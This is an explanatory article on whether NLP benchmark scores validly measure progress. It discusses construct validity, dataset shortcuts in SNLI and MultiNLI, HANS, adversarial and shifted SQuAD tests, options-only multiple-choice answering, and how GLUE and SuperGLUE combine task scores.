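# Validity of NLP benchmarks as measures of progress

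## What a benchmark is and what a score can show

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, including translation, search, question answering and, since the arrival of large language models, writing. Researchers report progress mostly as scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and many groups run their systems on the same one so that they can compare results. Developers announce new models with tables of these scores, and readers take them as evidence of what the models can do. The strength of that evidence depends on how the test was made, how it was run and, more than people tend to expect, how the conclusion is worded.

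### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. By this definition, a test that only its inventors run is not a benchmark. It may be a good test, but researchers can't use it to settle disagreements between groups.

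Each question or task in the set is an item. The answers that count as correct make up the answer key (many papers say "gold labels"), and the metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a score. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of items on which the system's answer matches the key. Because people write the key, it is less reliable than its name suggests. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, give the example of part-of-speech tagging, the labelling of each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Human judges agree with one another on these labels about as often as programs agree with the judges. Yet when a program disagrees with a judge, this counts as the program's error rather than as a difference of opinion, as it would between two judges.

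Many benchmarks are divided into training data and test data. Developers may use the training data freely to build or tune a system, but they are supposed to keep the test data out of development so that a system cannot score well by memorizing the test items. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores on the test data. The harness is the setup used to run and score a model, including the software that feeds in the items, the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts, any tools such as a calculator, and the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text. Two groups with different harnesses can get different scores from the same model on the same items.

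### From one word problem to a claim

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2021. In one problem, Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? She bakes 8 dozen cookies, or 96, so each person gets 6. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that human writers composed the problems, that each takes between two and eight steps to solve, and that about 1,000 of them serve as test data.

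*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides the inference from "the model answered 6" to "the model can reason" into four parts: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. The phenomenon, which psychologists call the construct, is the ability that the test's builders want to measure. For GSM8K, it is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

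The task is to solve short word problems, which involves more than the construct. To solve the cookie problem, a solver has to know that a dozen is twelve and work out from the sentence that there are four batches of two dozen each, which is reading rather than mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty lies both in interpreting the question and in reasoning through the steps. Because their models also made arithmetic errors, they let the models use a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have preferred the benchmark itself to include some such provision, since otherwise scores will differ with the testing setup.

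The metric depends only on the final number, so a system that just added the first two numbers in the problem, 4 and 2, would also get 6 and receive full credit. Across a thousand varied items, such coincidences add little to a score. But a flawed method that gives the right answer on many of the items could add a lot, and no one could tell from the score.

The same GSM8K score can be used to support claims of different breadth. "This model solves most problems of the GSM8K type" stays close to the test items. "This model can do school mathematics" is a broader claim, and "this model reasons logically" is much broader still. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but ask for greater clarity when scores are interpreted as evidence of logical reasoning.

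Even the most modest claim reaches past the items themselves. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the statistics. The error that a benchmark run yields is an average over its n test items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the system's answer to item i, yᵢ is the answer in the key, and ℓ is the penalty, for instance 0 for a match and 1 for a miss, in which case accuracy is 1 minus the average penalty. People want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over all the items that might have been on the test. The observed error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test items had no influence on how the system was built, if they are independent draws from a single population, and if there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. But the population is narrow. For GSM8K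 it is roughly the problems that the same writers would have produced under the same instructions, and adding more such problems would not make the observed error an estimate of the error on mathematics in general.

### Construct validity

Inferring something about the construct from the expected error requires a different kind of assumption, which psychologists have studied for longer than computer scientists have. Psychologists also use answers to test questions to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the reasoning as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M supports the inference I only together with the assumptions A. On this view, validity is a property of an interpretation of the scores, not of the test, so the question of whether GSM8K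 is valid is incomplete until somebody states the claim its scores are meant to support.

Validity has several parts, and a test can be strong on one and weak on another. Content validity is how well a test covers the ability it is meant to measure. A reading test on which every answer is a name or a date leaves out most of what readers do. Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same ability, so systems that lead on one reading test should also lead on a second one with different texts. Discriminant validity is a lack of correlation with tests of unrelated things. If scores on a grammar test rise and fall with knowledge of geography, the test is partly measuring geography. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance outside the test. A translation score would have it if a publisher could use it to predict how much correcting the output will need.

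Benchmarks commonly fail in two ways. They may miss important aspects of the construct, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call construct underrepresentation, or their scores may depend on something irrelevant to it. Bean and colleagues give an example of the first. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

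Predictive validity is the part of validity that paying customers care about, and evidence for it has often been poor. Church and Hestness report that their colleague Jack Godfrey observed a large gap between systems' performance on standard academic tests and their performance on the real tasks of sponsors in government and industry. Raji and colleagues quote two NLP researchers, Bowman and Dahl, who know of no simple test for whether a benchmark validly measures an ability. Without one, researchers can only collect evidence for each assumption behind a claim and limit the claim to what that evidence supports.

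### How shared tests became the custom

For much of its history, the field worked without benchmarks. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of NLP researchers, senior faculty recalled a small community in which everyone knew everyone and people judged systems by demonstration. One described the performance metric of those days as "Oh my God it does that?" Church and Hestness recall less fondly that computational linguists belonged to schools, that reviewers gave high grades to papers from their own school and low grades to the others, and that personalities counted for more than facts.

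Pressure from funders forced the change. The engineer John Pierce had argued that research of this kind was sold by glamour and deceit and yielded no "simple, clear, sure knowledge", and by the mid-1980s American funders had largely lost patience with artificial intelligence. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, proposed rigorous testing as a way to regain their support. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, traces TIMIT, one of the oldest benchmark datasets, to a DARPA speech recognition programme of 1986. TIMIT contains 6,300 recorded utterances by 630 speakers. It was first released on CD-ROM in December 1988, already divided into training and test portions.

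*Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) describes how the programmes worked. Organisers first consulted the researchers and published a detailed task definition. A neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote the scoring software and released it at the start. Participants received training data and practice test data, while the organisers held back the real test data for periodic public evaluations. There, all participants had to disclose their methods and results. Some researchers resented this and compared it to being back in first grade. But because scoring was automatic and the code was public, people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

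Accounts differ on whether benchmarks helped cause the "AI winter", the long slump in funding, or helped end it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates DARPA's first speech benchmark to 1987 and says that poor results on it helped cause the slump. Liberman, like Church and Hestness, puts the slump first and says that the evaluations allowed funding to resume. *Datasets* gives the same order, which is also a better fit for a programme designed in 1986 to win over reluctant funders. Evaluation by metrics also seems to have spread unevenly within DARPA, since one researcher in the interview study credited the agency's insistence on metrics to Anthony Tether, who became its director only in 2001.

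Shared evaluations in information extraction, document retrieval, machine translation and word-sense disambiguation followed. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but the norm ten years later. Shared evaluations were attractive because rival schools that agreed on little else could agree on a number, and once the data existed, comparing methods took almost no effort. Researchers who claimed to have a better method could also be publicly shown to be wrong, on data they had never seen. Liberman adds that groups without DARPA funding took part too because they valued the exchange of methods and results.

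### Goodhart's law

By 2017 Church, who had helped bring evaluation back, was complaining that the literature was turning into a giant leaderboard, with numbers that kept improving while insight declined. His worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once it becomes a target. A score and the ability it is meant to measure mostly rise and fall together as long as nobody is aiming at the score. Once publication or sales depend on it, people look for every way to raise it, including ways that don't improve the ability. In an early case from the late 1980s, computer makers each published speed figures for applications of their own choosing. Church and Hestness think the companies probably put great effort into impressive results that might not carry over to the buyer's own work.

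If hundreds of groups try out ideas on one benchmark and keep those that raise the score, the surviving methods will be especially suited to that benchmark, even if every group is honest. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, can also happen in good faith, because developers now train models on huge collections of web text and the test items are often on the web. A benchmark also becomes less useful through saturation, when the best systems score so near the attainable maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them.

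Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and the best-studied counterexample comes from computer vision. Researchers competed intensely for most of a decade on ImageNet, a public benchmark for naming the object in a photograph. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test with new photographs, following the original collection procedure. Models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same, and the newer, more accurate models lost less than the older ones. If the field had been gradually fitting its models to the old test items, the newer models should have lost at least as much. Recht and colleagues instead attribute the drop to subtle differences between the two sets of photographs.

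### Three claims that a score may support

People use benchmark scores to claim that a system has an ability, that one system is better than another, and that the field has advanced. The ImageNet result shows that these claims are separate. They need different evidence, and a benchmark that is sound for one can be useless for another.

A claim about a model's ability depends on its absolute score. Someone who concludes that a model reads well because it got 90% on a reading test is assuming that the result holds beyond those particular items, and benchmarks have their weakest record here. Moritz Hardt observes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that accuracies do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar.

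Rankings have carried over much better, at least in the ImageNet years, and a ranking is enough to support a claim that one system beats another. Some mistakes in the answer key do little harm if they affect every system's score about equally. But the systems must be tested with the same harness and have had similar exposure to the test material. Similar exposure is hard to ensure with language models because outsiders seldom know what a model has trained on. The weaker of two models may therefore win because it had more training relevant to the test. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay proposes giving every model the same task-specific training just before the test to even out their preparation. It also warns that rankings that combine many tasks are less stable, since adding a few weak models to the list can change the order at the top.

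The usual evidence that a field has progressed over time is an improving best score on a fixed test, such as the fall in ImageNet error from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that gains of this kind indicate real improvement at classifying images, since models that did better on ImageNet tended to do better on other image tests too. They do not accept the error rates as estimates of how well the models classify images in general. The size of the progress is therefore much less well supported than its direction.

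Researchers disagree about how far such a claim can extend. Hardt argues that anyone who accepts that progress in artificial intelligence is real must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. That is a fair point about benchmarks as a way of organising research, but it does not make any particular score a good measure of progress. Raji and colleagues grant that benchmarks are useful for tightly defined tasks such as speech recognition. They object to collections of tests that makers or users present as measures of general language understanding, because any such collection is finite and its builders tend to use whatever data is at hand. They also cite machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff's complaint about two popular small datasets, one for telling iris species apart and one for sorting mushrooms. Wagstaff wrote that legions of researchers had competed for the best classifier,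 with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

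## Language inference and reading tests: right answers without understanding

In the second half of the 2010s, researchers who wanted to show that a system understood language often turned to natural language inference. In this task, the system reads a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. The correct label is entailment if someone who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true, contradiction if they would conclude that it is false, and neutral if they couldn't tell. Choosing the label can require knowledge of grammar, word meanings and everyday life. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, quote the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg's view that solving the task perfectly "entails human level understanding of language".

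### Three sentences per caption

Systems of that period needed hundreds of thousands of training examples, far more than a few experts could write. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI, 2015), Bowman and colleagues used Flickr photo captions as premises and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write the hypotheses. A worker saw a caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. This produced about 570,000 pairs. MultiNLI, or MNLI, used the same procedure with premises from fiction, personal letters, telephone conversations and other sources. It later became part of the GLUE suite.

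Workers develop routines when they have to invent sentences quickly. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) shows three such routines in the sentences written for one SNLI caption, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the entailed sentence, the worker made the caption vaguer: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For the neutral sentence, the worker added a purpose: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." For the contradiction, the worker used "not": "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." A reader who had never seen the caption could make a good guess at all three labels.

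The instructions encouraged these habits. The sample caption described two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors." In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words that most strongly indicated entailment. The sample neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick", which also gives a purpose. Other clues came from the photographs. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" easily contradicted the many captions about dogs. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral.

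### Scoring well on half an item

To test how well such clues predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained and tested a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It treated each hypothesis as a collection of words and word pairs. Without the premise, the question has no sensible answer, so the classifier should have done about as well as always choosing the most common label, which would be right on 34.3% of SNLI and about 35% of MultiNLI. Instead, it scored 67.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on test items from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on items from other genres.

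A system that gets only part of each item is called a partial-input baseline. Poliak and colleagues ran one on ten inference datasets at about the same time, using a neural network adapted from a competitive inference system. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. On one dataset, which researchers had generated automatically from annotations of semantic roles, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system had scored 80.6% using both sentences. It beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets but gained nothing on the other four. The weakness is therefore not inherent in the task, though Poliak and colleagues found no simple rule connecting it to how a dataset was made.

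To learn about the systems as well as the benchmarks, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into easy items, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and hard items, which it had got wrong. They then retested three leading systems. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such systems rely heavily on the clues in the hypothesis.

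The gap doesn't establish that much. A system that had learned only the classifier's clues would get nearly every hard item wrong, but DIIN got almost three-quarters of them right, so it must have used other information, most likely the premise. Some easy items may also be easy because their clues reflect valid inferences. The word "animal" is a clue to entailment partly because a dog is an animal, and knowing that is part of knowing English. For the same reason, Gururangan and colleagues hesitated to recommend deleting the easy items. Deletion can also create new shortcuts. Removing the contradictions that contain "no", for example, makes the word a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction.

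### Whether a system takes the shortcut

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue that a system's success without the premise doesn't show how it behaves when it has the premise. They use a thought experiment like this one: a person who practises on test items with half the text missing has to learn to guess from the clues, but might learn to do the task properly if given the whole text.

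They tested this by rewriting the premises of SNLI items that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, since these items were the most likely to contain clues. They changed each premise so that the correct label changed, and kept the hypothesis the same. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise she was walking an ox in a green field, so the hypothesis contradicted it. In the new premise the ox was carrying her through the Sahara. A system that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before, which would now be wrong.

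Srikanth and Rudinger tested RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of Google's language model BERT, on the edited items after training it on the ordinary SNLI data with all its clues. It was right 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time for the change from neutral to entailment. A word-counting model with access to both sentences got only 16% of the edited SNLI items right, so word-level clues could not explain RoBERTa's accuracy. A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), covered more tasks and datasets, but found that some models given the full input still rely on clues from only part of it, depending on the task and the data.

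A high partial-input score is thus a reason to doubt a benchmark, but it is weak evidence that a particular system relies on shortcuts. The doubt is serious because if one system can reach 67% without doing the task, the ordinary score cannot show how much of another system's 90% came from inference.

### Items on which the shortcut fails

A better way to catch a system using a shortcut is to write items on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this with HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They suspected that systems were following three rules of thumb based on sentence form. They generated 30,000 items from thirty sentence templates, with the rule giving the right answer in half of them and the wrong one in the other half, as in the examples below. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment,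 so guessing would yield 50%.

| Rule of thumb | Premise | Hypothesis (does not follow) | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any sentence built from the premise's words follows | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of the premise's words follows | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
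| Constituent: any complete grammatical unit of the premise follows | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI (trained the existing model further on that dataset), and it scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS it answered "entailment" almost regardless of what the sentences meant. When the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom, as with doctors visiting a lawyer and a lawyer visiting doctors, it got none right. Its average over all the HANS items was about 55%, close to chance, because it was right on nearly all of one half and wrong on most of the other.

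People don't make this pattern of mistakes. Three linguists unfamiliar with HANS scored 97% on it. Mechanical Turk workers scored 76%, but they did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise.

BERT's poor result on HANS may reflect its training data rather than a limit of the model. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in MultiNLI's training data that fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 that break it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could account for them with a separate rule about "not". The data therefore contained very little evidence against the overlap rule. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of the original training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%.

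That near-perfect score warrants as much caution as the low one, because the new training examples came from the same templates as the test. When the researchers left some sentence types out of training, BERT did well on some of them and failed completely on others. HANS showed only that a BERT model trained on MultiNLI in the usual way had not learned the general ability that many people would have inferred from its 84% score.

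Two models with the same score may also work in different ways. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, with only random differences between the runs. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their scores on the HANS items that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some of the 100 models used sentence structure, while others failed with a strategy close to treating the sentence as an unordered bag of words.

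*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with standard training still gets only about 10%, 1% and 5% of the non-entailed items right for the three rules. The most successful correction method raised these figures to about 55%, 19% and 35%.

### Finding the answer in a paragraph

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016, tests reading comprehension. Crowd workers read paragraphs from Wikipedia and wrote more than 100,000 questions whose answers appear in the paragraph word for word. The system has to mark the stretch of text that answers the question. Researchers score it in two ways. Exact match is the share of answers identical to an accepted one, and F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words:

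F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the system's words that are in the accepted answer, and R is the share of the accepted answer's words that the system included. If the accepted answer is "John Elway" and the system marks "quarterback John Elway", then P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The test score is the average F1 over all questions, usually on a scale of 100.

By 2017 the best system had an F1 score of 84.7, against a human baseline of 91.2. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, doubted that systems read nearly as well as people. They added to the end of each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. A program replaced names, numbers and other key words in the question with similar or opposite ones, made up an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. Crowd workers then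 corrected the grammar.

One question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the accompanying paragraph shows it was John Elway. Jia and Liang added a sentence to the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A leading system that had answered correctly then chose Jeff Dean. Adding sentences like this lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published systems from 75.4 to 36.4.

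Part of that drop occurred because the procedure tried up to five distracting sentences on each system and kept whichever lowered its score most. Human scores also fell under this worst-case rule, from 92.6 to 79.5, largely through ordinary slips. In a fairer comparison, using a single randomly chosen distracting sentence, people lost only 3.4 points, but the sixteen systems still dropped to an average of about 47. The attack also changed the ranking, with the system that originally scored best, a version of ReasoNet, falling to joint fifth.

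Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on ordinary text that nobody had designed to confuse them. They collected new questions by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, once with new Wikipedia articles and once with each of three other kinds of text.

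| Source of the new paragraphs | Average difference from SQuAD score, systems (F1 points) | Drop for human readers (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The scores held on Wikipedia text, so almost four years of competition on the same test questions had not visibly inflated them. This matches the ImageNet result for photographs. Systems with higher SQuAD scores also tended to do better on all four new test sets. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points on the Amazon reviews, so the gap between the two scores was smaller for better systems.

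The absolute scores carried over much less well. XLNet, the top system, matched the human readers on SQuAD at 95.1, but it scored 81.7 on the Amazon reviews, where the humans scored 92.1. It also lost nearly 10 points on New York Times articles, far more than similar systems did. The human readers were the researchers themselves, who had first practised on 500 questions, so they set a higher standard than casual readers would. Miller and colleagues found that the types of answers, the sentence structure and the reasoning the questions required explained little of the drop in scores.

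Jia and Liang's result is compatible with this one. The leaderboard recorded real gains at finding answers in text, and those gains carried over to other kinds of writing. But it was a poor guide to how close the systems came to human readers on those other kinds of writing, or to how they would handle a misleading sentence.

### Newer models on the old tests

None of these scores comes from the models of 2026. Developers largely stopped reporting scores on inference tests when large language models arrived. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that among the papers announcing major large language models, only the one for GPT-3 gave such a score. They therefore tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, using versions without the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

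With no worked examples in the instructions, most results were poor. With a few examples, the best models scored 80% to 90% on some of the tests, and the researchers found no sign that test items in the training data had inflated the scores. On *Adversarial NLI*, whose items people wrote to fool earlier models, the best models scored no higher than 70%. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reported that models trained on hypotheses alone did badly on it, so that shortcut, at least, helps less on this test.

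Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI answers by the largest Llama model that were wrong according to the answer key, and found that every item was open to interpretation. On one item, 31 of 100 human judges agreed with the model, and on another, most did. Near the top of the scale, a higher MultiNLI score may therefore reflect a model's agreement with the original annotators more than its skill at inference.

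More recent HANS scores are low, and they come mainly from small models or models with very little task training. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), the Gemma 3 chat model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored about 52%. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports 50% to 57% for models trained on only 32 SNLI examples. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA and a Qwen model trained on a small part of MultiNLI got 39% and 45% of the non-entailed items right. Building general guidance about the task into the training raised these scores to about 48% and 50%. Training on a little inference data still seems to teach a model the old shortcut, or at least not to remove it.

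Stronger models do very well on a related task, judging whether syllogisms are valid. A syllogism is a short argument whose conclusion may be absurd yet follow from the premises, or true yet not follow, so a solver has to attend to form. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged validity correctly 99.6% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 99.5%. These results make it unlikely that leading models would still treat shared words as proof that one sentence follows from another, although they are not HANS scores.

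Distracting text remained a problem for longer. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested GPT-4, a leading model then but now well behind the frontier, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Two plausible but irrelevant paragraphs lowered its F1 score from 87.1 to 79.9, and four lowered it from 91.1 to 77.0.

### Answering from the options alone

Researchers can also run the partial-input experiment on the many multiple-choice benchmarks for large language models, by deleting the question and leaving only the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each, it got 39%, where guessing would give 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which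 has ten options, it got 41%, where guessing would give 10%. A language model had written many of the extra wrong answers for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues think such machine-written options make the problem worse.

Attempts to repair these tests have had mixed success. Other researchers had noticed that models could often pick the right continuation in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, without seeing the preceding text, so they selected a cleaner subset called GoldenSwag. But the options-only classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%). The cleaning had worked against models that were only shown the options, but not against a classifier trained on them.

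A classifier trained to answer from the options alone shows what clues they contain, but not whether an ordinary model uses them, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, therefore gave only the options to twelve existing models, without training them for the task. All twelve scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting the models reason step by step before answering significantly improved their scores with the question included in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but improved their options-only scores in only 15.

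The models' written reasoning suggested how they answered without seeing the questions, and sometimes the strategy was as shallow as the critics feared. In one item, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, reasoning that it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. The engine was correct because the missing question was about exothermic reactions, which release heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose the right answer.

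More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves or inferred the missing question. When a model guessed at the question on ARC, its guess matched the original in meaning in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that such success is not always a flaw, since reconstructing a missing question takes knowledge and skill. However, their main analysis covers 180 samples of reasoning, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and they could not rule out that the models had seen some questions in training.

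Even when models reason in this better way, the benchmark has a problem, because recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one, and most users ask questions without giving options. Chandak and colleagues propose to remove the options, let the model answer in its own words and have a second language model check whether the answer means the same as the one in the key. On a set of mathematics problems, they measured how well several grading methods agreed with a program that checks answers by fixed rules, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A very small language model that compared answers with the key scored 0.97. Multiple-choice grading scored 0.26, mostly because it gave credit to models that could not produce the answer without the options.

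The change also altered the ranking of several models, so it affects comparisons between systems as well as absolute scores. But it works only where the question alone determines the answer, so questions like "Which of the following is true?" have to keep their options.

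## GLUE and SuperGLUE: one combined score and the human baseline

Each test described so far covers one task, so a system could do well on one and be useless for the others, while people use the same knowledge of English to judge a film review and to find an answer in an encyclopedia. To encourage systems with that range, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English datasets into one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, with a single score and a public leaderboard.

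Two of the tasks involve single sentences. In CoLA the system judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST-2 whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Three more tasks involve comparing two sentences. In MRPC and QQP the system judges whether they match in meaning, and in STS-B how closely. The other four tasks test inference. MultiNLI has the shortcuts already described, QNLI reuses the questions of SQuAD, RTE comes from a series of annual competitions, and WNLI tests whether the system can tell what a pronoun refers to. In one item of this type, a large ball crashes through a table because "it was made of styrofoam", and the system has to work out that "it" is the table.

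GLUE's training sets range from 634 examples for WNLI to 393,000 for MultiNLI. Wang and colleagues deliberately included small ones, expecting a model to do well on them only if it had also learned from other data.

### One number from nine tasks

The GLUE score is the plain average of the nine task scores:

GLUE = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9

If a task has two metrics, such as accuracy and F1, the task score is the average of the two. SuperGLUE, the successor of 2019, uses the same rule with eight tasks, and its makers explained that they had no fair criterion for weighting the tasks differently. But equal weights are also a choice, and another choice can reverse a ranking. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

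| | Film reviews | Inference | Grammar | Average, equal weights | Average, weights of 40%, 40% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 80 | 50 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| System B | 85 | 78 | 65 | 76.0 | 78.2 |

System B leads by one point if the tasks count equally, but System A leads by 1.8 points if grammar counts half as much as each other task. Neither weighting is wrong, and a company that sorts customer reviews would have good reason to prefer the second.

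The average also combines scores that are not comparable. GLUE scores CoLA by a correlation coefficient on which uninformed guessing gets 0, whereas a system that always gives the more common answer on WNLI gets 65.1. Because every task has equal weight, each item in a small test set counts for more. QQP has about 391,000 test items and WNLI has 146, so one WNLI item moves the GLUE score roughly 2,700 times as much as one QQP item.

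### How quickly the scores rose

When Wang and colleagues launched GLUE in 2018, the best system they tried scored 70.0. BERT then scored 80.5. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured a human baseline of 87.1. On 24 May 2019, while they were writing the paper, the best system was BigBird, a variant of BERT, with 83.9. By early July XLNet had scored 88.4, which was 1.3 points above the human baseline, although machines beat people on only four of the nine tasks.

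The date when models passed the human baseline on GLUE depended heavily on WNLI. BigBird scored 65.1 on WNLI, the same as always giving the more common answer, while people scored 95.9. On the other eight tasks, BigBird averaged 86.2 in May, slightly above the human average of 85.9. However, BigBird was scored on a revised QNLI test, on which BERT did 1.6 points better than on the original, so it is fairer to call BigBird and people level. Researchers then found a way to generate extra training data for WNLI, which raised accuracy on it to 90.4%. A gain of that size adds 2.8 points to the GLUE average, and the record rose by 4.5 points between late May and early July. Much of the apparent leap in general language understanding could therefore have come from one test of 146 items.

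GLUE also came with a diagnostic set that did not count towards the average. It contained about 1,100 handmade inference items, each built around a feature such as double negation. By mid-2019, systems had reached only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while six NLP researchers had averaged 0.80 on a sample of the items.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built *SuperGLUE*, a harder suite, after models passed the human baseline on GLUE. They kept RTE and the pronoun test, asked the field for proposals, received about thirty and chose six more tasks, several of them with longer texts. They looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and current systems could not. A version of BERT with extra training scored 71.5, and people scored 89.8.

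That 18-point gap arose partly because Wang and colleagues dropped candidate tasks on which BERT came close to their human baseline or beat it. On PAWS-Wiki, a test of whether similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and crowd workers 84%. Dropping such tasks makes sense for a benchmark meant to last, but it makes the gap weak evidence of how far BERT trailed people on language tasks in general.

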